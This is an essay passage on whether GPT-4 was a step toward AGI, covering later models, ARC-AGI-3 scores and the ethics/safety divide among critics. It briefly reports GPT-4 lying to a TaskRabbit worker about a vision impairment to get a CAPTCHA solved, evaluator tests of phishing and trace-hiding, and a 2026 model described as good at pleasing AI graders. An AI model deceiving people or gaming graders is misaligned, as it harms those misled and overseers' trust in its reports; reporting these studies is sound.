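One could describe a system that scores 27% as an early and incomplete AGI, but a score above zero can't be enough, because a pocket calculator would presumably earn a little for "number facility", one of the abilities listed under speed. So Marcus's 2023 question of why a calculator doesn't count still needs an answer. Hendrycks and colleagues add a way to state how incomplete a system is, which the Microsoft team's label didn't do.

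### Failures that later models overcame

Marcus has several times published questions that the current model got wrong. GPT-3 could answer most of those that GPT-2 had missed, and GPT-4 could answer most of those that GPT-3 had missed. In early 2025 he listed mistakes that the free version of ChatGPT made in tables of American states. OpenAI's o1, a newer model that wrote out long chains of reasoning before answering, didn't make them.

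This record should make us cautious about treating any single failure as proof that language models have reached a limit. It is weaker evidence that the later models reason, because his questions were public. A better test uses unpublished problems and directly addresses GPT-4's weaknesses in planning and learning.

The test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that François Chollet co-founded. Players get no instructions, so they must find out what each move does, guess the goal, and plan how to reach it. GPT-4 lost at tic-tac-toe, a game whose rules must have appeared many times in its training text. In ARC-AGI-3, players can't look up the rules, and the foundation checked that people could solve every game.

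In the spring of 2026, the best models could barely play the games in ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and GPT-6.2 reached 100% in November.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra played in September. It kept notes in its own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. When the testers let it write programs, it built a maze solver for a game with guards, then added code to fight them and predict where patrols would go. In its best-scoring setup, it finished 96% of levels in fewer moves than the median person who completed them. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer moves, because it thought a machine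 might need much more trial and error.

Later models also seem to have met Bubeck's 2023 standard of proving theorems that people don't know how to prove, since AI systems have now helped mathematicians solve long-standing problems.

Other weaknesses lasted longer. Bubeck said GPT-4 would need two things to qualify as AGI, memory and the ability to learn. More than two years later, GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. It also did no better than GPT-4 at retrieving what it knew, an area that includes not making things up. Some people who discussed the Sparks paper in 2023 thought programmers could add external memory fairly easily, which now looks too optimistic.

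### What developers added after GPT-4

Companies did several things other than making GPT-4 bigger to get Astra. If size alone had produced Astra, that would be a good answer to the first-step fallacy.

Developers added much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. They used this to teach models to write long reasoning before answering, in which the models could try an approach, find a mistake and start again. They also gave models tools, such as one for running their own code. Epoch AI found that its index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. OpenAI introduced o1 later that year, so the new methods probably explain part of the change.

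Marcus took the turn to these methods as proof that he had been right. In May 2022 Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, had written "It’s all about scale now! The Game is Over!" By the end of 2024, Microsoft's chief executive was recommending longer reasoning as something new to scale up, and Marcus thought the companies had accepted that more data and bigger models would not produce AGI. But he also thought longer reasoning was "probably not enough" to rescue generative AI. He noted that companies mostly demonstrated it on mathematics and code, where a program can check huge numbers of answers, and doubted it would work as well in the open-ended real world.

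Marcus was probably right that the 2023 approach needed additions, and too pessimistic about how much they would improve it. That essay was about how little the newest models had improved. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, Marcus (2026) called Astra "pretty impressive" and noted that several reports suggested a genuine advance.

The new methods did not replace text prediction. Reinforcement learning works by rewarding success, so it cannot teach a model to solve a problem that the model never gets right. Developers therefore start with a model that has already learned a great deal from predicting text, as GPT-4 had. GPT-4 had done much better at arithmetic when the Microsoft team prompted it to write out the steps, and Zvi Mowshowitz had suggested that it might be able to plan if it wrote its plan down. Developers later trained models to write out their steps at length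 without being asked. This extended something GPT-4 could already do a little, which makes GPT-4 look more like the Wrights' aeroplane than like the balloon.

Marcus, on the other side, had long campaigned for systems that build explicit symbolic models of the world, often facing hostility from people who thought neural networks would be enough. He found it "extraordinarily" vindicating that Astra created and used such models when it played ARC-AGI-3. If symbolic models were what GPT-4 lacked, its successors improved by becoming more like the systems he had recommended.

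Yet Astra wrote the shorthand in the game notes as text. That would mean a language model learned to use the symbols, rather than being replaced by a separate device. Marcus complained that OpenAI had said little about how the system worked, so nobody outside the company can be sure of this. He also didn't know how robust the ability was, which he called the key question.

Researchers could test this by taking base models as capable as GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, giving each the same reinforcement learning and tools, and comparing how well they solve new problems. If only the GPT-4-level model became good at them, GPT-4's abilities would have been a necessary step. If the weakest model did almost as well, most of the improvement would have come from the reinforcement learning and tools.

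Without that experiment, the most likely conclusion is that GPT-4 was a step toward the systems of 2026, because developers built them by extending the same kind of model. Calling GPT-4 a step toward AGI also assumes that those systems are AGI or will lead to it.

### "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here"

In their October 2023 essay "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here", Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the models of that year were already generally intelligent. They compared them to ENIAC, the 1945 machine still recognized as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although today's computers are far faster and more reliable. They predicted that people would likewise recognize the models of 2023, decades later, as the first true AGI.

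They argued that these models covered many topics, tasks and languages, could handle images and sometimes sound, and could follow instructions for tasks that nobody had trained them on. The last ability mattered most to their case, because it meant that a model could do things its designers had never thought of.

In *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, an episode of their podcast, Bender and Hanna (2023) went through the essay almost line by line. They noted that its opening claim linked to the Sparks paper, which they had already critiqued that spring. They objected that many of the tasks the essay listed were one task, because the model continues a piece of text whether someone asks for a story, a summary or customer support, and people interpret the result as an answer. Bender called the claim that such models could "in principle" handle any sense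 or movement a "citation to the future", because it relied on technology that didn't exist.

Her complaint about the future applies to the ENIAC comparison too. We can call ENIAC the first of its kind because we know what came next, whereas Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were asking readers to accept a similar judgment before knowing what would follow. A mathematician can also define what it means for a computer to be general-purpose and show that a particular design qualifies, however slow it is, but there is no such definition of general intelligence to apply to GPT-4.

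The objection that GPT-4 performs only one task, responding to text with text, is less convincing. People taking written exams in law, history and chemistry do the same, but we don't conclude that the three subjects require only one ability. A model must get very different things right to continue a proof than to continue a love letter.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also suggested four reasons why people were reluctant to acknowledge AGI, including attachment to rival theories and a belief that people are special. Bender pointed out that this assumes AGI exists. None of the four reasons was that people had looked at the evidence and found it poor. She also said that a machine meant to do everything can't be tested, and that critics don't have to invent a better test, because "the burden of proof lies with the people making the extraordinary claims". That seems fair, but nobody could meet that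 burden if no test could ever count, and by 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues had at least shown how one might try.

Bubeck and Bender still disagreed almost as much when they debated in March 2025. Marcus sometimes used language more favorable to the idea that GPT-4 was a first step. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* reports a talk from the end of that year in which he insisted that language models were not AGI but said they gave people a chance to think about what the world would be like with it. A dress rehearsal usually comes just before the performance and has the same cast, so the comparison probably suggests that GPT-4 was closer to AGI than he meant.

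### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

The argument returned on a larger scale when OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026. In Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Greg Brockman, the company's president, predicted that people would look back and date the creation of AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model". Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's 2023 essay made a similar argument about a different model. If AGI arrived with Astra, they were three years early. Sam Altman had already said late in 2025 that AGI "kinda went whooshing by", according to NDTV's *Every Tech Bro Loves His Movable AGI Goalpost*.

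Much of the excitement was about Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize had run the test with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and it scored 62.7% at best. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which kept the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long conversations instead of losing parts of them.

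The harness affected Astra's score more than how long it reasoned. Without extra reasoning, Astra scored 35.2% with the Standard harness and 96.7% with the adapter. OpenAI had found something similar with GPT-5.6, which struggled to learn over time partly because the standard software discarded its reasoning and cut off the start of long games.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats this as a serious blow to the claim. It is certainly a reason not to compare the 99.9% score with another model's score on the Standard harness. But people remember what they were thinking a minute ago when they play a game, and nobody considers that cheating. More interestingly, Astra needed help from the surrounding software to keep track of its earlier reasoning. This is a small, temporary version of the memory that Bubeck had said GPT-4 lacked, and adding it made a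 huge difference.

ARC Prize called Astra a step change but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The games in its test have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life, and ARC Prize had warned when it launched the test that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. This restraint carries some weight because the foundation designed the test and had an obvious interest in the test being important.

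Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, was less restrained. On 6 September he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", and credited Astra, which OpenAI had trained on Nvidia's chips. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own chief scientist called for extreme caution the same day. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counts two earlier times Huang had announced AGI. In March he had meant by AGI a system that could create a billion-dollar company, but he didn't mention that standard in September.

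Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, much as critics had asked about Microsoft in 2023. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes his complaint that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus also called the post an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". He had his own standard, a bet about ten tasks that he had made with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, at the end of 2024. According to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026), Marcus thought Astra might manage one or two of them.

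Forrester objects that Marcus had changed the test. Marcus had helped to define AGI as the abilities of a well-educated adult, but several of the ten tasks seem more like tests of superintelligence. Forrester has a point about some of them, such as writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, which hardly any well-educated adult could do. Others are fairer, such as laughing at the right moments in a film or mastering a new video game within hours.

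The film test dates back to 2014, so Marcus didn't invent it to exclude Astra. He explains it in *Not on the Best Path*, an interview with Hoffmann. When a character in a film reveals that he sees dead people, everyone in the cinema realizes that something they had believed about the story is false. Marcus said he would be "genuinely impressed" by a machine that could follow new films in this way as reliably as an average person. This clear commitment would be a better basis for an argument with Huang than the screenplay.

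Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, looked for signs of AGI in interest rates. If investors expected machines to make everyone much richer, people would have less reason to save and companies would want to borrow more, so real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise. His rule of thumb, which Roytburg reports, is about one percentage point for each extra point of economic growth, so growth of 10% a year would mean real rates near 10%. Rates had risen three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on AI, but Astra's launch barely moved them. Rates reflect investors' expectations, which may be wrong. Those expectations are also about economic growth, and an AGI that was expensive or unreliable might not transform the economy.

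### Smarter models and stranger gaps

More models caught up with Astra that autumn. ARC Prize lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% on ARC-AGI-3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, both in November, so the test could no longer separate the best systems.

Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, thought Fable 5.2 was "almost" AGI. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he uses the term for an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He asked Fable to turn a tiny USB keyboard into a game console, and it figured out how the keys' lights worked from the code of two other apps and wrote six games. When he asked for a business that would earn $20,000 a year, it considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter for equipment sales reps, which it researched by reading the public agendas of 201 local governments. He still found it well behind people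 in important areas, but these gaps were harder to describe than the simple errors of earlier models.

In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz described one such gap in GPT-6.2 Astra. He wrote that the model could solve extremely hard problems but had extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. It also seemed to him very good at producing whatever an AI grader would mark highly. This fits Marcus's prediction that the new training would work best where answers are easy to check, though Mowshowitz was describing one model and thought earlier ones had overcome the problem.

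Later that month, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. If the proof is correct, it far exceeds the standard that Bubeck set in 2023. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun replied that it was a strange kind of superintelligence that still couldn't drive a car anywhere, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours.

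One reader replied that the teenager had in fact trained for 17 years. That is a reasonable objection to the 20-hour figure, since a learner driver already knows what a pedestrian is and how objects move. But LeCun had also pointed out that companies have billions of hours of driving data, and 17 years is only about 150,000 hours, including sleep.

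## How far the reactions followed the ethics and safety divide

According to a common account, ethics researchers rejected the Sparks paper's claim and safety researchers accepted it. That split would make sense, since people who think general intelligence is close have more reason to fear losing control of it.

This account can be tested by checking whether each respondent accepted that GPT-4 was a step toward general intelligence and which harms they prioritized.

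In the table below, "accepted" means the respondent called GPT-4 a general intelligence or a step toward one, or cited the Sparks paper as evidence that AI was approaching general intelligence. "Rejected" means they denied this or said the paper gave no good reason to believe it. "Present" means they gave most weight to harms that systems like GPT-4 could already cause, such as falsehoods and discrimination. "Catastrophe" means they gave most weight to people losing control of AI or dying out. A blank means the respondent's view isn't clear from the source, even if it is easy to guess.

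Maarten Sap's and Alison Gopnik's remarks come from a May 2023 New York Times story, which Khaleej Times republished as *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*. Max Planck researcher Andrea Martin spoke to Clark for *Artificial General Intelligence remains a distant dream despite LLM boom* (2023).

| Respondent | Source | Step toward general intelligence? | Harms put first |
|---|---|---|---|
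| Bubeck and co-authors | Sparks paper, 22 March 2023 | Accepted | Present |
| Pause letter's authors | Future of Life Institute, 22 March 2023 | Accepted | Catastrophe |
| Gary Marcus | Communications of the ACM, March 2023 | Rejected | Present |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Review of the paper, 2023 | | Catastrophe |
| Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell | DAIR, 31 March 2023 | | Present |
| Emily Bender | Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, 7 April 2023 | Rejected | Present |
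| Alex Hanna | Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, 7 April 2023 | Rejected | Present |
| Max Tegmark | TIME essay, April 2023 | Accepted | Catastrophe |
| Maarten Sap | Khaleej Times, May 2023 | Rejected | |
| Alison Gopnik | Khaleej Times, May 2023 | | |
| Andrea Martin | Clark, 4 July 2023 | Rejected | |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here", October 2023 | Accepted | |

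Only six of the twelve rows answer both questions. Five of those six fit the common account, and the Microsoft team's doesn't.

That is weaker support than it looks. Of the six, three accepted the claim and two put catastrophe first. If we shuffled the answers about harm at random, the chance that both "catastrophe" answers would go to people who had accepted the claim is

C(3, 2) / C(6, 2) = 3/15,

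or one in five. The rows aren't independent either, since Bender and Hanna were speaking on the same podcast and Tegmark organized the pause letter. And these are prominent people, mostly ones with a large audience or a journalist's phone call to answer, so the table can't tell us what proportion of either field believed anything.

### Responses that fit

Bender and Hanna are the clearest cases. In the episode where they discussed the Sparks paper, they also spent half an hour on OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, which covers both kinds of harm. The card describes how the Alignment Research Center, a safety non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could do things like carry out a phishing attack or hide its traces on a server. In one example, the model asks a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asks if it is a robot, the model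 claims to have a vision impairment.

The press gave this example a lot of attention. Bender called the whole exercise ridiculous and pointed out that OpenAI didn't say what the researchers had typed or when the model's text went to the worker. Those details matter because, if people were prompting GPT-4 at every step, the example shows that it could write a convincing lie but much less about what it would do on its own.

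Hanna wanted reporters to read the appendix instead. In one example there, a prompt asked for antisemitism that would get past Twitter's moderators, and the released model's answer expressed dislike of people "who follow Judaism". It also still wrote a program that scored people's attractiveness by race and gender. Hanna said she had seen no coverage of these examples. She also thought OpenAI's two paragraphs on privacy were far too little, given research showing that people could extract personal information from language models.

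Emily Bender and Alex Hanna treated attacking exaggerated claims and exposing present harms as parts of one job. Their podcast's description, quoted in 404 Media's *Ridicule as Praxis (with Emily Bender and Alex Hanna)*, says that it "deflates AI hype" and draws attention to "real harms". Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of "Stochastic Parrots", took a similar view of the pause letter, telling Reuters, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". She and two of her co-authors have a blank in the table because their joint statement attacked the letter's talk of "human-competitive intelligence" without mentioning the Sparks paper, though they would probably have rejected the paper's claim too.

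The pause letter is harder to classify. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reprints its questions about jobs, about nonhuman minds that might replace us, and about "loss of control of our civilization". These follow a question about propaganda, so if we classified the letter by the order of its questions, it would count as putting present harms first.

The letter called for a pause only on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, so GPT-4 itself could still have been used to produce propaganda. This suggests that the main concern was catastrophe. Hanna also noticed that most of the works in the letter's first footnote were about existential risk and alignment. She found two exceptions, "Stochastic Parrots" at the start of the list and a paper on the ethical and social risks of language models at the end, and perhaps a third on jobs.

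People who are convinced that GPT-4 is nearly intelligent may start to worry about extinction, but those who already worry about extinction may also be quicker to see intelligence in GPT-4. Which belief came first can't be determined from this episode.

### Marcus, Mowshowitz and the Microsoft team

Marcus has the same two answers as Bender, but he signed the letter that she attacked. Some early signatures were fake, but GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause* (2023) lists him among those the institute said it had confirmed. Hendrix's *AI researchers, executives call for pause on training new systems* (2023) also names him, and The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio, business leaders and scientists call for AI pause* describes him as a "language model critic".

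In his essay for Communications of the ACM, Marcus called the new systems "extraordinarily powerful yet unreliable". He compared them to a product that might end democracy or give people fatal medical advice. If Microsoft and OpenAI wouldn't be open about their models, he wrote, "we must contemplate shutting these projects down".

Marcus thought GPT-4 was dangerous partly because it wasn't intelligent enough to be reliable, and companies were giving it to huge numbers of people anyway. In the common account, AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes more intelligent, but Marcus's reasoning let him reject the Sparks paper and still want to stop the next model. Bender preferred to make companies accountable for what their models wrote. This disagreement doesn't show up in the table because neither of its two questions is about what people wanted to do.

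Mowshowitz's entry is blank because he thought the answer depended on how AGI was defined. If his doubt that GPT-4 was close to AGI counts as a rejection, his case contradicts the common account, because he still feared catastrophe.

The Microsoft team also contradicts this account. They made the claim, but the harms in their section on society were mostly ones that ethics researchers had been describing for years. This is perhaps weak evidence, since such lists had become a usual part of papers on language models. The team may have included these harms because they thought such a paper should, rather than because these were the harms that worried them.

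Michal Kosinski, who reported that GPT-3.5 passed tests of theory of mind, was a plainer example of someone who believed a model could do something remarkable without being afraid of it. He thought the model had picked up something like an understanding of other minds, a claim about as bold as some of Microsoft's. But he told Stanford Graduate School of Business that he didn't claim it had goals, or that it wanted to escape and destroy humanity, "of course not".

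### Objections from people on neither side

The New York Times quoted two critics by name, Sap and Gopnik, and neither said in the story which harms mattered most. Gopnik's row is blank in both columns because someone can doubt that GPT-4 reasons like a person and still think it was a step toward general intelligence.

Clark interviewed three researchers who study the mind and brain, and they disagreed. Martin objected to the idea of general intelligence itself, because she saw very little evidence of a single trait behind people's scores on different tests. She also complained about the human feedback that companies use to train their models. She said cognitive science conferences in the 1990s and 2000s wouldn't have allowed work done this way. She worried that a model trained to please its judges will look good to them whether or not it thinks as they do.

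Tali Sharot, a neuroscientist at University College London, was more generous. She defined intelligence as the ability to learn and acquire knowledge and skills, and said language models could certainly do this. She thought people confused being intelligent with being human. But she also said the models were "not thinking at all", which makes her position hard to classify.

Her colleague Caswell Barry, who studies memory, thought OpenAI might struggle to keep improving its models, because it had already used a large share of the text that was easy to find online and couldn't simply get ten times more. He saw no solid sign that such a model could form and manipulate abstract concepts, whereas the Microsoft team had written that GPT-4 could clearly "manipulate complex concepts". Barry also said that eugenics and cultural bias had influenced the history of the idea of AGI. Bender had made much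 the same complaint, so this ethics argument had at least one supporter, Barry, whose work was partly funded by DeepMind and Nvidia.

These five people objected, or partly agreed, for reasons from their own fields. None of them argued that the paper was wrong because it distracted from present harms, or right because the danger was urgent. The common account either leaves them out or, because they were skeptical, treats them as allies of the ethics side.

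Enthusiasm also came from outside both the ethics and safety groups. In May 2023 Jason Abaluck, an economist at Yale, wrote on Twitter that anyone who didn't think AGI was coming soon needed to explain why they knew better than expert AI researchers.

### What the pause letter's signatories wanted

People who signed the pause letter did not necessarily fear extinction or believe the paper cited in its third footnote. Isabella Struckman, a student at MIT, and Sofie Kupiec, a recent graduate, questioned 37 signatories through interviews and questionnaires and summarized the answers in Communications of the ACM.

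Many of the 37 were not mainly worried about existential risk, and many neither expected a pause nor argued for one. They all agreed that companies were deploying advanced AI too fast. Some hoped the letter would give cautious developers an excuse to slow down. Others wanted to hurry regulators along or correct the public's picture of AI, which they thought swung between existential threat and miracle cure.

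Their specific worries were typical of the ethics side, which produced "Stochastic Parrots." They all worried about jobs, and they also talked about convincing falsehoods, people becoming attached to chatbots, and the power of a few large companies. Some also mentioned abusive conditions for the workers who label training data and the environmental harm from large models, two of the ethics side's oldest complaints.

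The 37 people interviewed were a tiny share of the tens of thousands who signed, and people who agree to an interview may have more complicated views than those who don't. Struckman and Kupiec also write "many" and "some" in their summary without giving counts. Still, the interviews are enough to show that a signature is poor evidence of what someone feared most. The Future of Life Institute similarly warned in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that its answers didn't necessarily reflect the signatories' views.

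The letter's critics tended to blur this. Bender and Hanna introduced it to listeners as the work of "the very people poised to profit" from selling more AI. That fits Musk well enough, who had a business interest in AI, and perhaps the few Google and DeepMind employees who signed. It fits Marcus poorly, and The Decoder noted that nobody from OpenAI was among the first 1,125 names. Roytburg and Miller instead overstate the agreement, citing "broad support" for the proposed moratorium as evidence that the two communities had something in common. Struckman and Kupiec did find some common ground, but the best-known ethics researchers had attacked the letter within days.

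### Why the reactions were easy to sort

The timing helped link reactions to the paper with reactions to the pause letter, which came out within a week of it. Soon afterwards, Bender and Hanna criticized both within the same hour, following a footnote from the letter to the paper. Anyone who came across the argument then would have seen critics of the letter also attacking the paper, and might well have assumed that liking one meant liking the other.

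The title also made it easier to take sides, because a person can be for or against "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" without reading 155 pages. Most of what the paper reported, such as GPT-4's score on sums with numbers up to 200, gave people little reason to do so. If Microsoft had used only the subtitle, "Early experiments with GPT-4", people would probably have argued about individual experiments, and journalists would have had less to put in a headline.

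The press then set enthusiasts against skeptics. The New York Times asked whether the industry was building something like human intelligence or whether some of its brightest minds were "letting their imaginations get the best of them". There were other possibilities, and the story was more careful than its question. Ece Kamar, a co-author of the paper, told the newspaper, as a critic might, that GPT-4's apparently human behaviours "are not always consistent".

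Shorter versions of the story left out much of this. PYMNTS reported that Microsoft's claims had sparked a debate, and quoted Peter Lee's astonishment and Sap's complaint about "P.R. pitches" a few lines apart. OnMSFT's *Microsoft says new AI exhibits signs of human like reasoning abilities* added "but critics disagree" to its headline. Sap had said that the Microsoft team admitted their approach might not meet scientific standards, but OnMSFT wrote that Sap himself had noted that such papers might not meet them. This paraphrase turned the team's admission into a critic's accusation and made the two sides look further apart than they were.

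Journalists also included people in the debate who hadn't responded to the paper. Clark counts Grady Booch, a well-known software engineer, among those who disagreed with Microsoft, because Booch had said on Twitter that AGI wouldn't happen in our lifetime. The tweet's identification number dates it to January 2023, two months before the paper came out.

Axios connected the paper to the pause letter and divided people into "pragmatists", who thought AI would eventually match patterns well enough to work as well as a person, and "essentialists", who thought human beings would always have something special, such as a body or a soul. This philosophical disagreement is real, but it has little to do with ethics and safety, and it fits the critics badly. Marcus has spent years recommending ways to build better AI. Bender objected that nobody had shown that the tests measured intelligence, and someone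 who believes machines might one day be intelligent could make the same objection.

Axios also wrote that many people signed the letter out of concern that a sentient AI might wreck the planet. The letter asks about minds that might outsmart us, but its argument doesn't depend on those minds having feelings. Struckman and Kupiec's interviews suggest that many signatories had more ordinary worries.

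Headlines about the letter followed the ethics and safety divide more closely. PC Gamer reported that the letter was "getting blasted by the very researchers it cites". Several of them did criticize it, and criticism made a much better news story than partial agreement.

### A survey of 111 experts

A survey allows a better comparison than a table of famous names because everyone answers the same questions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports 111 responses to a questionnaire sent to 1,090 people, mostly people who had published machine learning papers. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI as AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists, a much higher standard than the Microsoft team's.

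The average answers to four of the statements were:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

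This supports half of the common account. Safety researchers were more likely to think current methods could lead to AGI, and more worried about catastrophe.

The safety column, however, probably represents only seven people, because every figure in it gives a whole number when multiplied by 7, allowing for rounding (3.57 × 7 ≈ 25). Answers to the statement about existing methods had a standard deviation of 1.18, so an average of seven answers would typically be off by about 0.45 (1.18/√7) by chance. The gap of 1.17 between safety researchers and academics is more than twice that, and is probably real for the sort of people who responded. But most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also funded the study, and they may not be typical of their field.

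The survey can't be used to test the other half of the account, about ethics researchers, because it had no category for them. Most of the academics surveyed build or study machine learning systems, so their doubts about AGI aren't evidence of what Bender's colleagues think.

Among all the survey's respondents, only 27% agreed that existing methods could produce AGI, but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least half of them (77% minus 27%) thought catastrophic risks deserved concern but did not agree that existing methods could produce AGI. Something like Marcus's combination of views may therefore be the most common position among experts, even though it looks odd beside the usual account of an ethics and safety divide.

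People's written answers show why. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, one person replied, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" For this person, the danger depended on whether today's methods could produce general AI. Another said the biggest misconception was that people who warn of catastrophe are talking only about language models. For that person, the warning would still apply even if models like GPT-4 never led to general AI.

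Field describes two general outlooks, AI as a tool people can control and AI as an agent they can't. The most strongly correlated beliefs were about whether future AI would have its own goals, whether it would try to preserve itself and whether people could turn it off. He suggests that some skepticism comes from not having read the safety literature. People who knew the term "instrumental convergence" (the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation) were less likely to think the risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it, which could explain some of the correlation.

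He also had respondents read a short passage, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article, and then asked for their views again. Their views hardly changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, and only 87 people reached this stage. But the result fits what happened in 2023, when most of the people in the first table responded to the Sparks paper much as their earlier writing suggested they would.

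### Who works with whom

Studies of the research literature can show how separate the two fields are, though they don't measure what researchers believe. Roytburg and Miller looked at chains of co-authors, where two researchers are one step apart if they have written a paper together and two steps apart if they share a co-author. Five or fewer steps connected a safety researcher to an ethics researcher in 16.9% of cases. When they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random among the same people, the figure was 21.5%. So the two groups are somewhat further apart than they would be by chance.

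They also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest chains between the fields, and concluded that contact between the two depends on a handful of people. That conclusion overstates what is special about this divide, because the figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having many co-authors, as happens in other sciences.

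Roytburg and Miller used co-authorship instead of citations because a citation may be hostile or made in passing. The pause letter's first footnote, for example, cites "Stochastic Parrots", whose authors were appalled to find themselves there. A citation study would still count it as a link from safety to ethics. But Roytburg and Miller's data come only from conference proceedings and leave out preprints and blogs. The Sparks paper was a preprint, and almost everything in the first table appeared in a newspaper, a podcast, an open letter or a post online.
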